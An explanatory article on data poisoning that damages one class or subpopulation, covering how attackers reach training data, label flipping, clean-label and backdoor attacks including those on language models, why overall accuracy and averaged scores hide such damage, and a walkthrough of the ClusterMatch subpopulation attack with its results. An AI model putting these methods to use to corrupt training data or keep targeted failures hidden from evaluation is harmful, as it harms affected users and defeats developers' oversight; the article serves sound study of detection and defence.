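# Data poisoning that harms one class: how it works and why overall accuracy hides it

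## Data poisoning and how widely its damage spreads

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker has chosen, without needing access to the model itself. The first known case dates from 2006 and targeted software that generated detection signatures for computer worms, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025). Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models.

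Some data poisoning makes a model worse at everything. Other poisoning ruins its performance on one class of input and leaves the rest almost unchanged, which makes the damage much harder to notice than a general decline.

### How a classifier learns, and who can reach its data

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a message "phishing" or "personal", or an image "cat" or "truck". To build one, a developer collects examples labeled with the correct class, sets some aside, and trains the model on the rest. A neural network, the most common kind of model in this research, usually starts with random internal numbers, called parameters. For a small batch of examples, the network computes a probability for each class, a loss function measures how far those probabilities are from the labels, and the training algorithm adjusts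 every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The algorithm repeats this with each batch and goes through the whole training set many times.

Poisoning exploits the fact that this loss is an average over whatever examples the training set contains. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) calls the intended dataset D and the set of poisoned examples D<sub>p</sub>. The developer means to minimise the loss on D but in fact minimises it on D and D<sub>p</sub> together. The algorithm is working correctly when it does this, because it fits the bad examples by the same rule as the good ones.

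After training, the developer runs the model on the examples set aside earlier and compares its answers with their labels. Because the model has never seen these examples, this held-out test estimates how it will do on new inputs, and developers usually deploy a model that scores well. They later retrain most deployed classifiers because old examples stop reflecting current conditions. Each round of retraining gives an attacker another chance to poison the data. NIST describes detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks, which operators often retrain on readings from the running plant because the signals drift over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during that period can get the detector to accept them as normal, so that it later misses the real attack.

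Outsiders can reach the data by several routes, of which web scraping is the best documented. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that some of the domains on these lists have expired, so anyone can buy them and serve a different picture under the old caption. For $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million. They described a similar weakness in Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in it even if an editor reverts the page minutes later. The team also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already exploited expired domains, and found none. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement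 wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who post corrupted material in the hope that future models will be trained on it, and adds that AI companies make this harder by filtering their data.

Users supply training data too. A mail service that treats its customers' spam reports as labels lets every account holder slightly influence the next version of the filter. Jagielski and colleagues mention Google's word-prediction models, which learn from data on Android phones, and OpenAI's GPT-2, which was trained on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. An attacker with a handful of phones or accounts could add material to such training data.

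Bought or borrowed data carries the same risk, since a corrupted file at the supplier reaches every customer. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) lists tainted open-source datasets and insiders among the ways an attacker can introduce poisoned data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* summarises a 2025 information sheet in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners treat data as part of the AI supply chain.

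In federated learning, the central server cannot inspect the training data, because each participant trains on private examples and sends only the resulting model changes for the server to combine. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) reports that participants who deliberately mislabel one class can lower the shared model's performance on that class. However, a review of the field, *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), also cites work in which wrong labels did little harm, perhaps because combining the changes diluted their effect.

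### What the test measures

A confusion matrix is the standard table for showing test results. It has one row for each true class and one column for each class the model can predict. The invented example below is for a poisoned mail filter tested on 1,000 messages.

| True class | Classified as personal | Classified as promotional | Classified as phishing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 630 | 14 | 6 | 650 |
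| Promotional | 16 | 280 | 4 | 300 |
| Phishing | 17 | 3 | 30 | 50 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal: 630, 280 and 30, or 940 in total. Overall accuracy, the share of all test examples that the model classifies correctly, is therefore 94%. Class recall is the share of one class's test examples, shown in a single row, that the model assigns to that class. For phishing it is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the lower it is, the more phishing gets through. Precision is calculated from a column. Of the 40 messages that the filter marked as phishing, 30 were phishing, so precision is 75%. A filter with low precision stops legitimate mail.

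None of these figures says how much of the failure is due to the poison, because an honest model also makes mistakes. For that one needs the same model trained on clean data. Jagielski and colleagues define two differences, which in plain notation are:

target damage = P(poisoned model errs | input in the attacked group) − P(clean model errs | input in the attacked group)

collateral damage = P(poisoned model errs | input outside the group) − P(clean model errs | input outside the group)

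Suppose the clean filter caught 45 of the 50 phishing messages and classified 912 of the other 950 messages correctly. The poison then raised its error on phishing from 10% to 40%, so the target damage is 30 percentage points. Its error on the other messages rose from 4.0% to 4.2%, so the collateral damage is 0.2 points. An attacker who wants to stay hidden tries to make the target damage large while keeping the collateral damage near zero.

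A researcher can compute both because she trains the model with and without the poison, but a company that unknowingly trained on poisoned data has only the poisoned model and perhaps an earlier version to compare it with.

### From every input to a single one

Poisoning attacks can be ranked by breadth using the same two quantities. Jagielski and colleagues have the attacker choose a filter, a function that returns 1 for inputs the model should get wrong and 0 for all others. The damage is wider when the filter returns 1 for more inputs.

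A poisoning attack that targets every input is called an availability attack because it aims to make the system useless. It causes no collateral damage, since no inputs fall outside the target. NIST describes an early example in which attackers sent spam containing long runs of words from ordinary correspondence. The spam filter learned to associate those words with spam and began to block genuine mail. According to Jagielski and colleagues, availability attacks usually require poisoning a relatively large fraction of the training data, for example 10% or 20%.

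In a small experiment reported in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and gave random wrong labels to as much as 20% of the training set. At 20%, logistic regression fell from 90.1% overall accuracy to 83.0%, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point. Khan and Abusaqer conclude that the damage was broad because macro-F1, a score that averages precision and recall over the classes, fell in step with accuracy. This is weak evidence, because with ten classes of about equal size, the average of the ten recalls nearly equals overall accuracy even if all the errors fall in one class. Broad damage is a more reasonable expectation because they picked the images at random.

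In a class attack, the filter selects only the inputs of one class, and all of them. This is the victim class, whose recall the attacker wants to lower. In the mail example, it is phishing. Zhao and Lao (2020) added the explicit aim of sparing every other class in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*.

A subpopulation attack can be even narrower, or it can cut across classes. A subpopulation is a set of inputs that resemble each other by some measure, and it may have no label of its own. For example, phishing messages that imitate one bank would be a subpopulation within a class, while all messages in Portuguese would span three classes. The attack has to work on members of the group that the attacker has never seen, so Jagielski and colleagues measure target damage on fresh test data.

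Targeted attacks are the narrowest kind. They aim at one or a few inputs that the attacker knows in advance, and they can require very little poison. Carlini and colleagues simulated such an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the training set, and in 60% of trials changed how the resulting model classified one chosen picture. However, a single average success rate hides which targets were easy and which were hard, as *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) points out.

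How widely the damage spreads largely determines whether ordinary monitoring detects it. NIST observes that availability attacks are usually detectable because they lower the standard metrics. An attack that makes the model misclassify a single picture doesn't change those metrics, but it harms only people who depend on that picture. Attacks on a class or subpopulation fall in between. They can affect a steady stream of real inputs even when the affected examples make up only a small part of the test set.

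Researchers do not name these attacks consistently. Many surveys list only two kinds, either "untargeted" and "targeted" or, as in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), "availability" and "integrity" attacks. An attack on one class fits neither pair well. Zhao and Lao present theirs as a form of availability attack, whereas other writers would call it targeted. Checking which inputs the model gets wrong is safer than relying on the name.

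### Backdoors

A backdoor attack does not belong on this scale, because the failure depends on a trigger that the attacker later adds to the input. *Poisoning attacks* (Severi and Oprea, 2021) explains the original version, BadNets, from 2017, step by step. The attacker chooses a small pattern of pixels and a target class, stamps the pattern on some of the training images and changes their labels to that class. The model learns to connect the pattern with the target class. It then classifies normal images as usual, but assigns any image with the pattern to the target class.

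Khan and Abusaqer reproduced this using a white square three pixels wide in the corner of each poisoned image as the trigger. The trigger worked on 96.7% to 100% of the test images that carried it, across two image datasets, three classifiers and every poisoning rate they tried. Overall accuracy on clean digits stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the unpoisoned model's. Language models are vulnerable to the same kind of attack. Mohus and colleagues cite findings that roughly 250 documents are enough to manipulate a model's behaviour, whatever the size of the model or its dataset.

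Some works, including *Securing AI Systems* (2025), classify backdoors as targeted attacks because they too affect only specific inputs. But NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data. A backdoored model can have normal recall in every class as long as no trigger appears, so a class-by-class test on ordinary data would find nothing wrong. A model with a poisoned victim class fails on ordinary inputs from ordinary users, with no further action by the attacker, so testing the right inputs can reveal the failure.

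### Wrong labels, correct labels and honest mistakes

Label flipping is the simplest way to poison a classifier. The attacker takes ordinary inputs and gives them a wrong label, such as labeling real phishing messages "promotional". According to eCampusOntario's open textbook chapter *Attack Method and Examples*, this shifts the boundary that the model draws between the two classes. Genuine phishing messages then end up on the wrong side. How far the damage spreads depends on which messages the attacker relabels. *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration* (2022) distinguishes random flips, which are meant to lower accuracy in all classes, from flips confined to one class, which are meant to cause errors in that class without lowering overall accuracy much. The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of some base, and it can mislead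 unless the base is clear. If a training set of 20,000 messages contains 200 that imitate one bank, and an attacker adds 200 more with the wrong label, the rate is 100% of the original messages imitating that bank but only 1% of the original training set.

Clean-label poisoning alters the inputs but leaves their labels correct. It suits an attacker who can submit data but cannot control how it is labelled. NIST's example is malware detection, where anyone can send a file to a threat-intelligence platform and antivirus software then labels it. One common method, feature collision, exploits the model's internal representation of inputs. To have a certain picture of a dog classified as a cat, the attacker slightly changes the pixels of a cat picture until the network represents it much as it represents the dog. A human annotator still sees a cat and labels it correctly. Training on that example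 then teaches the network to classify inputs with similar representations, including the dog picture, as cats. Checking labels against inputs will not expose the poisoned examples, because each one has to pass for a normal example.

The same harm can occur without an attacker. Carlini and colleagues note that neural networks tolerate a good deal of random label noise, while a tiny amount of deliberately placed noise can produce specific errors. Much of that difference comes from which examples are mislabeled. Suppose a new team of annotators misreads its instructions and always marks one kind of phishing message as promotional. The training set is then identical to the one a label-flipping attacker would have produced, and so is the model, because training doesn't depend on why a label is wrong. But an attacker can look for the examples that do the most damage, so accidental mislabeling will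 probably need more wrong labels to do equal harm.

In the invented mail filter, recall on phishing dropped from 90% to 60%, but overall accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 94.0%. A developer might easily attribute that small drop to a different month's mail, so the model could pass its usual test while failing on phishing.

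## Why overall accuracy barely moves when one class fails

The poisoned mail filter missed 15 extra phishing messages, which were 30% of the phishing in the test but only 1.5% of all messages. Overall accuracy gives every message equal weight, so it can barely change even when a small class loses much of its recall.

### The accuracy identity

Suppose a test set has N examples, n<sub>c</sub> of them belong to class c, and the model classifies k<sub>c</sub> of those correctly. Overall accuracy is the sum of k<sub>c</sub> / N over all classes. Each term equals (n<sub>c</sub> / N) × (k<sub>c</sub> / n<sub>c</sub>), which is the class's share of the test set multiplied by its recall. Therefore:

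overall accuracy = sum over all classes of (share of the test set × class recall)

When a developer tests two models on the same examples, the shares stay the same and only the recalls can differ. Treating all the classes except the victim as one group gives the fall in accuracy in terms of the two kinds of damage:

fall in overall accuracy = (victim's share × target damage) + (remaining share × collateral damage)

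The mail filter's overall accuracy fell by 5% × 30 points plus 95% × 0.21 points, or 1.7 points. The formula holds for any model and any attack. It also works for a subpopulation, using that group's share of the test set.

### A fraud detector

For example, a model that screens card payments might be tested on 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. The clean model catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags 100 honest payments, so its overall accuracy is 98.8%. After poisoning, it catches only 40 frauds and still wrongly flags 100 honest payments. Fraud recall has fallen 40 points, from 80% to 40%, but because only 1% of the payments are fraudulent, overall accuracy has fallen just 0.4 points, to 98.4%. A program that approved every payment would score 99.0%, higher than either model.

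If the poisoned model caught no fraud, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 points. One point of collateral damage, meaning 99 more honest payments flagged, would lower it by 0.99 points. A developer who compared these two models by overall accuracy would choose the one that catches no fraud. A missed fraud and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount, though they rarely cost a bank the same.

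The victim class can contribute at most 0.8 points to the fall in overall accuracy, which is its share of the test set times its recall before the attack. Dahme (2026), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, gives a looser limit, the victim class's share of the training data. But measured accuracy depends on the class's share of the test set, and the total loss can exceed 0.8 points if the attack also reduces accuracy on other classes.

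Dahme tested the idea on a small neural network that identifies vehicles from recordings made at Melbourne intersections. Cars made up 84.4% of the clips and trucks 2.7%. After 48 trucks were relabeled as cars, the model classified 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, but overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The relabeled clips were 0.5% of the whole dataset and about a quarter of the trucks used for training. If the clean model had recognised nearly all the trucks, losing them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. Dahme gives no truck recall for the clean model, which may already have missed many trucks, or accuracy on other classes may have improved. The paper also doesn't explain how its highest poisoning rate could relabel 192 trucks when the training set contained only about 182.

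### More classes, smaller falls

Overall accuracy can stay nearly the same when a class fails, even if that class isn't rare. In a test set with many classes of equal size, each class makes up a small share of the examples. The table shows what happens to overall accuracy when one class loses 50 points of recall.

| Number of equal classes | Fall in overall accuracy, no collateral damage | Average gain in the other classes that would cancel it | Fall from one point of collateral damage alone |
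|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 5.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 0.5 points | 0.51 points | 0.99 points |
| 1,000 | 0.05 points | 0.05 points | 0.999 points |

ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes and 50 validation images for each. If recall for one class falls by 50 percentage points, the model makes 25 more errors on the 50,000 images, and overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. Collateral damage that lowered recall by an average of one point across all classes, with no class losing much, would reduce overall accuracy by a full point, twenty times as much.

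### How gains elsewhere cancel the fall

The third column of the table matters because poisoning can itself produce such gains. Label flipping makes the model more likely to predict the class named on the wrong labels, so it also correctly classifies more true members of that class.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes. When 10% of the participants relabeled their dog images as cats, recall on dogs fell by 6.12 points, but recall on cats rose by 3.00 and the changes in the other eight classes added up to 0.17. Overall accuracy therefore fell by about 0.3 points, half of what the damage to dogs alone would have caused. In all six pairs of classes tested, the class that received the mislabeled images gained between 0.25 and 3.00 points of recall. With 40% of participants malicious, recall on dogs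 fell by 69.2 points, to zero. That loss alone would have lowered overall accuracy by 6.9 points, but overall accuracy fell by 3.9, from 78.3% to 74.4%.

The same thing could happen in the fraud detector. A model trained on frauds marked "honest" will probably flag fewer payments, both fraudulent and honest. If the number of frauds caught fell from 80 to 40 while false alarms fell from 100 to 60, overall accuracy would stay at 98.8%.

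Gains in other classes can even outweigh the loss in one, so that overall accuracy rises. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that modify a backdoored model to remove the backdoor while keeping its ordinary performance. In one case on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of equal size, the repair cut the trigger's success rate to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points on average, while the worst-hit class lost 24 to 26 points of recall. By the identity, an average gain of about one point across the other 99 classes was enough to offset that loss and produce the overall rise. Repair caused this damage, but the averaging works the same way for poison. Song and colleagues also found that the classes that suffered varied with the repair method and conditions, so a developer could not have known in advance which ones to watch.

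Ordinary training choices have similar effects. Developers often train image classifiers on random crops of each picture, which usually raises overall accuracy, but researchers found that strong cropping lowered accuracy on some ImageNet classes by as much as 20%. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, later traced part of the problem to crops that resemble another class. A tight crop of a car may show little more than a wheel but keep the label "car", so it is in effect accidentally mislabeled, and the model learns to label pictures of wheels as "car".

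However, much of the reported damage came from the test labels. Many ImageNet pictures fit more than one class. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any plausible label, average accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes fell by 1% instead of 5%. Accuracy on "barn spider" had seemed to drop from 63% to 47%, but under the corrected labels the strongest cropping gave the best result for that class. So when recall falls for one class, it makes sense to check the pictures and their labels before suspecting an attacker.

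### What other summary scores reveal

Several other scores also summarize test results in one number. The table gives them for the fraud detector. The last column shows the case where poisoning also removes 40 false alarms.

| Score | Clean model | Poisoned model | Poisoned model with fewer false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 89.5% | 69.5% | 69.7% |
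| F1 for fraud | 57.1% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| F1 for honest payments | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Macro F1 | 78.3% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Weighted F1 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Lowest class recall | 80% | 40% | 40% |

**Macro-averaged recall** is the plain average of the class recalls, so fraud counts for half the score despite making up 1% of payments. The score falls by 20 points, which makes the attack visible. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, shows that macro-averaged recall equals the accuracy the model would have if every class were equally common. Because of this equal weighting, it barely moves when one of many classes fails. With 1,000 classes, a 50-point fall in one class's recall lowers the average by only 0.05 points, whatever the size of the class. If that class made up 5% of the test examples, overall accuracy would fall by 2.5 points, so macro-averaged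 recall would hide the failure better than overall accuracy does.

With macro-averaged recall too, gains in one class can offset losses in another, even when there are very few classes. Opitz gives an example from a 2017 contest in which programs classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral. One of the two joint winners had class recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2%, while the fifth-placed system had 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%. The winner scored higher on macro-averaged recall, the contest's official measure, by 68.1% to 66.9%, although it missed nearly half of the tweets in one class.

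**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. On fraud it drops from 57.1% to 33.3%. But "F1" can refer to several calculations. *Metrics and scoring*, the guide in the Python library scikit-learn, explains that for two classes the function scores only the class marked as positive. If the developer had marked honest payments as positive, F1 would move by only 0.2 points. Weighted F1 multiplies each class's F1 by its share of the test, so a small class again has little effect on the score, and "micro" F1 over all classes is identical to accuracy. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes, though Opitz notes that some researchers use the same name for a different formula and that the two can differ by up to 50 points.

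F1 can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. If fraud became half as common and the model's recall on both classes stayed the same, a larger share of its flags would be false alarms, and F1 for fraud would drop from 57% to 42%, almost as low as in the last column of the table.

**Average loss** measures how much probability the model gave the correct class. The usual version, log loss, averages the negative natural logarithm of that probability over all examples. Suppose the clean model gave each of the 40 newly missed frauds a 90% probability of being fraud and the poisoned model gives them 10%. The loss on each rises from 0.11 to 2.30, which adds 0.009 to the average over all 10,000 payments. If the poisoned model gives them only 0.1%, the average rises by 0.027. Loss is therefore more sensitive than accuracy to confident mistakes, but it also weights each class by its share of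 the data. Raising the probability of the correct class on honest payments from 96% to 97% would lower the average by about 0.010, which would more than offset the 0.009 rise.

**Lowest class recall** isn't averaged with other classes, so in the fraud example it shows the whole 40-point fall. It shows less of the fall, or none, when another class already had lower recall than the victim. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested CLIP, which classifies a picture by matching it with written descriptions, on ImageNet. Overall accuracy was 64.1%, but ten classes had a recall of 0%. An attacker could have cut any other class from 90% to 40% without changing the minimum. The paper also averages the k lowest recalls to cover more of the weak classes. But the hundred lowest averaged 14.7%, so a victim at 40% would probably not have been among them.

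The geometric mean of the recalls, discussed by both Opitz and Shao et al., penalises weak classes more heavily than an ordinary average does. But if one class has zero recall, the whole score is zero and further damage can't lower it. When there are too many classes to list, Opitz suggests reporting how much their scores vary. This helps describe a model but would hardly reveal harm to a single class. For example, if 1,000 class recalls have a standard deviation of 10 points and a class with average recall falls by 50 points, the standard deviation rises only to 10.1.

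These scores miss the harmed class because they measure only the new model. Song and colleagues subtract each class's new recall from its old recall and report the largest fall. In a test with 1,000 classes, this would show the harmed class's full 50-point fall, whatever its original recall. The comparison requires an earlier model that was not poisoned, and with few test examples per class, the largest fall may be due to chance.

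### When the overall fall is visible

Overall accuracy does fall noticeably when the failing class makes up much of the test set. With two classes of equal size, a 50-point fall in recall on one lowers overall accuracy by 25 points. In Dahme's recordings, most of the clips were cars, so a fall of just 10 points in recall on cars would have lowered overall accuracy by 8.4 points.

Ten equal classes are an intermediate case. The 0.3-point fall in the federated experiment would be easy to overlook, since retraining a model on clean data can change its score by that much. A developer with an earlier result on the same test set would probably notice the 3.9-point fall that occurred when the dog class failed completely. But the developer would need the recall for each class to know whether every class had lost 3.9 points or one had failed while others improved.

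## How mislabelled examples damage one subpopulation

A confusion matrix has a row for each class but usually none for a subpopulation within a class, so it can hide a failure that affects only that group. For example, it counts photographs of green cars with other cars, and phishing that imitates one bank with other phishing. Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack on such groups, and most later work on the subject builds on it. Three researchers presented an early version at a 2019 workshop on AI in financial services, according to the references in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023). The full paper went online in 2020 and appeared at a security conference in 2021.

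### What the attacker knows and does

The attacker can add a small number of examples to the training set and choose their labels, but can't see the rest of the training set or alter the inputs that the finished model will receive. The attacker also doesn't know what kind of model the developer will train or how they will train it. The attacker's only real advantage is an auxiliary dataset, a separate collection of examples drawn from the same source as the developer's.

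Jagielski and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to have similar training data because public datasets exist for many tasks. But in their CIFAR-10 experiments, they split the training images evenly, giving 25,000 to the developer and 25,000 to the attacker. Someone trying to poison a bank's fraud detector would rarely have as much data as the bank.

The attack is label flipping. Suppose the training set contains m examples of the chosen group. The attacker picks a poisoning rate α, takes αm examples of the same group from the auxiliary data, gives them a wrong label and adds them to the training set. The original examples stay in the training set with their correct labels. In this section, the poisoning rate is relative to the group's original size, so a rate of 100% means one mislabelled example for every original one.

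Target and collateral damage compare the poisoned model with one trained on the clean data alone. Either can be negative, because the poisoned model may get some inputs right that the clean one gets wrong. Both measures also include differences that the poison didn't cause, since two networks trained on identical data usually disagree on some inputs because they start from different random parameters.

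### Two ways to choose the group

The attacker needs a filter that selects inputs the model can misclassify as a group. The first method, FeatureMatch, uses annotations that are more detailed than the labels or independent of them, such as the color of a car or the age and race of a person in a photograph. The attacker selects every example with a given combination of these annotations. This lets the attacker choose victims precisely, but it requires annotated data, and the model may not treat the chosen people or objects as similar.

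ClusterMatch needs no annotations. The attacker runs the auxiliary examples through a neural network and records the values in one of its inner layers, which gives a list of numbers for each example. Principal component analysis shortens each list (to ten numbers in the CIFAR-10 experiments). The k-means algorithm then sorts the examples into clusters, 100 in most experiments, by repeatedly assigning each example to the nearest cluster center and moving each center to the average of its members. The attacker picks one cluster, and a new input belongs to the targeted group if that cluster's center is the nearest.

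On a small CIFAR-10 network, the five worst-hit clusters lost an average of 12.3 percentage points of accuracy when the clusters came from the last layer, but only 7.3 when they came from raw pixels. Clustering on the last layer groups pictures by what the network uses to classify them, while clustering on raw pixels groups them by things like background color.

ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch where both were possible. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces that Jagielski and colleagues used for gender classification, the average damage to the five worst-hit groups at a poisoning rate of 200% was 33.5 points with ClusterMatch and 19.2 with FeatureMatch. But ClusterMatch gives the attacker less control, because they have to choose from the clusters the method produces. One cluster of faces, for example, consisted mostly of older white men. An attacker who wants to harm a particular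 group may find no cluster that matches it, but one who only wants a car to misread some kind of street sign can choose the most vulnerable cluster.

### Why the rest of the model survives

With the simplest classifiers, an attacker can't always confine the damage to the target group. A linear classifier separates two classes with a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions. *Poisoning Attacks and Subpopulation Susceptibility*, an illustrated online article, animates how the line moves as poisoned points are added. If the target group lies at the edge of its class, a slight tilt puts it on the wrong side of the line, and few other points change sides. If the group lies in the middle, the line can't reach it without also misclassifying many of its neighbors. Those neighbors' correct labels counteract the poison, and one such attack needed over 800 poisoned points.

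A more flexible model can bend the boundary around the group. In the extreme case, it decides each region of inputs using only the labels found there. *Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) calls a learner local when its prediction for any one example has almost the same distribution as its predictions for the example's whole subpopulation. A fully local learner that minimizes its number of errors has to give each subpopulation its most common label. If 200 training messages imitating one bank are labelled "phishing" and 201 are labelled "promotional", it will call all such messages promotional. Its predictions elsewhere stay the same because no labels there have changed. Jagielski and colleagues prove from this that some attack will always succeed against such a learner.

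Training a neural network on one example mainly affects its predictions for similar inputs, even though the network is not local by design. In the final layer, the score for a class is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the input. When training adjusts those weights to fit one example, the score of any other input changes in proportion to the dot product of the two representations, which is large when they point the same way and zero when they are perpendicular. Mislabeled pictures of green cars therefore change the scores of other green cars a lot, those of red cars less, and those of frogs hardly at all. If training also adjusts the earlier layers, the network can make its representations of green and red cars less similar, which reduces the conflict between their labels.

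If similarity spreads the error, similar targets should be easier to attack together than a mixed set. Jagielski and colleagues tested this with an existing attack called Witches' Brew, which makes small changes to training images to cause errors on targets known in advance. They targeted 30 CIFAR-10 images at a time, using 500 poisoned images, or 1% of the training set. The attack succeeded on 13.4% of the targets on average when they came from one cluster, compared with 7.2% when they were random images of a single class.

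The same reasoning explains why scattered mistakes do little harm to some models. If an annotator mislabels one picture in ten at random, nine of every ten neighbors of any picture still have the correct label and outvote the error. This may be why random label flips hardly affected the random forest tested by Khan and Abusaqer, which makes fairly local decisions. Their linear support vector machine, which fits straight boundaries to all the data at once, lost 2.75 points of overall accuracy on handwritten digits when only 5% of the training set was mislabeled.

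Large networks can also memorize wrong labels individually without losing the general rule. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained small two-layer networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and gave most of the examples wrong answers. Even with 80% of the labels wrong, they could extract an internal structure that solved new problems almost perfectly. The networks' own outputs were worse because fitting the wrong labels suppressed that structure. This shows that one network can hold both correct and false information, but it doesn't fully explain a subpopulation attack. Such an attack needs the false label to carry over to inputs the model has never seen, which requires the mislabelled examples to lie close together.

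Comparing a real network with two simple learners helps show how much its predictions depend on the most similar training examples. The first learner predicts the majority label in the group, so a poisoning rate of 50% does nothing, 100% produces a tie and 200% makes every answer wrong. The second copies the label of the single most similar training example. If poison and genuine examples are evenly mixed, it gets about 33%, 50% and 67% of the group wrong at those three rates. On the large CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the five worst clusters fell by an average of 29.4, 61.6 and 62.7 points at the same rates. This looks more like the second learner than the first, although the comparison is rough because these were the worst five of many clusters.

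### Results on four datasets

Jagielski and colleagues ran the attack on two sets of images, one of text and one of census records. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small network from scratch and also retrained VGG-16, a larger network already trained on ImageNet. For UTKFace, they retrained VGG-16 on 7,000 faces, once updating only the last layer and once updating the whole network. For IMDB, they trained BERT, a language model, on 12,500 film reviews to classify reviews as positive or negative. For UCI Adult, which contains 48,843 census records, they trained a small network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

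The table gives the ClusterMatch results. Damage is in percentage points, and the columns headed 50%, 100% and 200% show the worst-hit group at each poisoning rate.

| Dataset and model | Clean overall accuracy | 50% | 100% | 200% | Average of five worst groups at 100% | Mean collateral damage at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.2% | 16.1 | 17.0 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 1.4 |
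| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 86.3% | 42.6 | 73.8 | 74.2 | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, last layer retrained | 84.6% | 22.2 | 22.2 | 55.6 | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| UTKFace, all layers retrained | 96.3% | 28.6 | 50.0 | 45.5 | 38.5 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, last block of BERT retrained | 89.3% | 19.3 | 22.0 | 24.1 | 16.2 | −0.25 |
| IMDB, all of BERT retrained | 91.3% | 20.9 | 23.7 | 34.6 | 14.9 | 0.05 |
| UCI Adult | 83.7% | 33.3 | 37.5 | 66.7 | 34.3 | 1.4 |

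In the strongest result, poisoning lowered test accuracy on one CIFAR-10 cluster by 74 points, from 100% to 26%. Other clusters also had large drops, and the ten worst lost an average of 51.8 points.

The paper reports that this took 126 poisoned images, but its results table lists a size of 144 for the worst cluster. The 144 is an average over the three poisoning rates, and a different cluster can be the worst at each rate. The equivalent figure for one of the face models is 40.3, which can't be the size of a single cluster. At a poisoning rate of 100%, the number of poisoned images equals the size of the cluster, so if the worst cluster at that rate had 126 images, the worst clusters at the other two rates must have averaged 153.

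That is the most natural reading, but it isn't certain. For the small CIFAR-10 network, the paper reports 158 poisoned points at a rate of 50%. The group would then have contained 316 images, which is hard to reconcile with an average size of 127. The figure of 158 may be the size of the group instead. If the paper also gave the group's size for the larger network, and meant the 74.2-point result at a rate of 200%, the attack used 252 images. In either case, the poison made up between 0.5% and 1% of the 25,000 training images.

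Retraining the whole network made it more vulnerable on UTKFace, where the five worst groups lost 38.5 points instead of 13.2. This supports the idea that flexible models are easier to poison locally, since the network and its earlier training were the same in both cases. However, one of two figures in the results table for the fully retrained face model must be wrong, because the table lists 100% accuracy on the worst group after poisoning but also 50 points of target damage.

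The attack was weaker on film reviews. With all of BERT retrained, the five worst groups lost 14.9 points at a rate of 100% and 24.9 at 200%. Part of the reason may be that Jagielski and colleagues attacked only a sample of the clusters, because BERT is slow to train. They took ten each at low, medium and high confidence, and the worst of a sample is usually less bad than the worst of the full set. When they later tested defenses on the same model, the worst group lost 50.6 points before any defense was applied, so the weaker results in the table are not an upper limit for text.

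Altering mislabeled images can do more damage than flipping labels alone. On the face model with only its last layer retrained, Jagielski and colleagues also adjusted the pixels of the mislabeled images. At a poisoning rate of 100%, this raised the average damage over ten groups from 8.4 to 15.5 points. A more exact method, which estimates how each training example influences a given prediction, reached 38.6 points but took an average of 5.4 hours per attack. On the fully retrained model, the faster method of adjusting pixels did less damage than flipping labels alone, 18.2 points against 23.5. An attacker with no knowledge of the model therefore has little reason to do more than flip labels.

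### What the attack does to overall accuracy

Suppose the CIFAR-10 cluster makes up 1% of the test data. Target damage of 74 points then lowers overall accuracy by 0.74 points, and collateral damage of 1.3 points on the other 99% lowers it by another 1.29. Overall accuracy therefore falls by about two points, from 86.3% to 84.3%.

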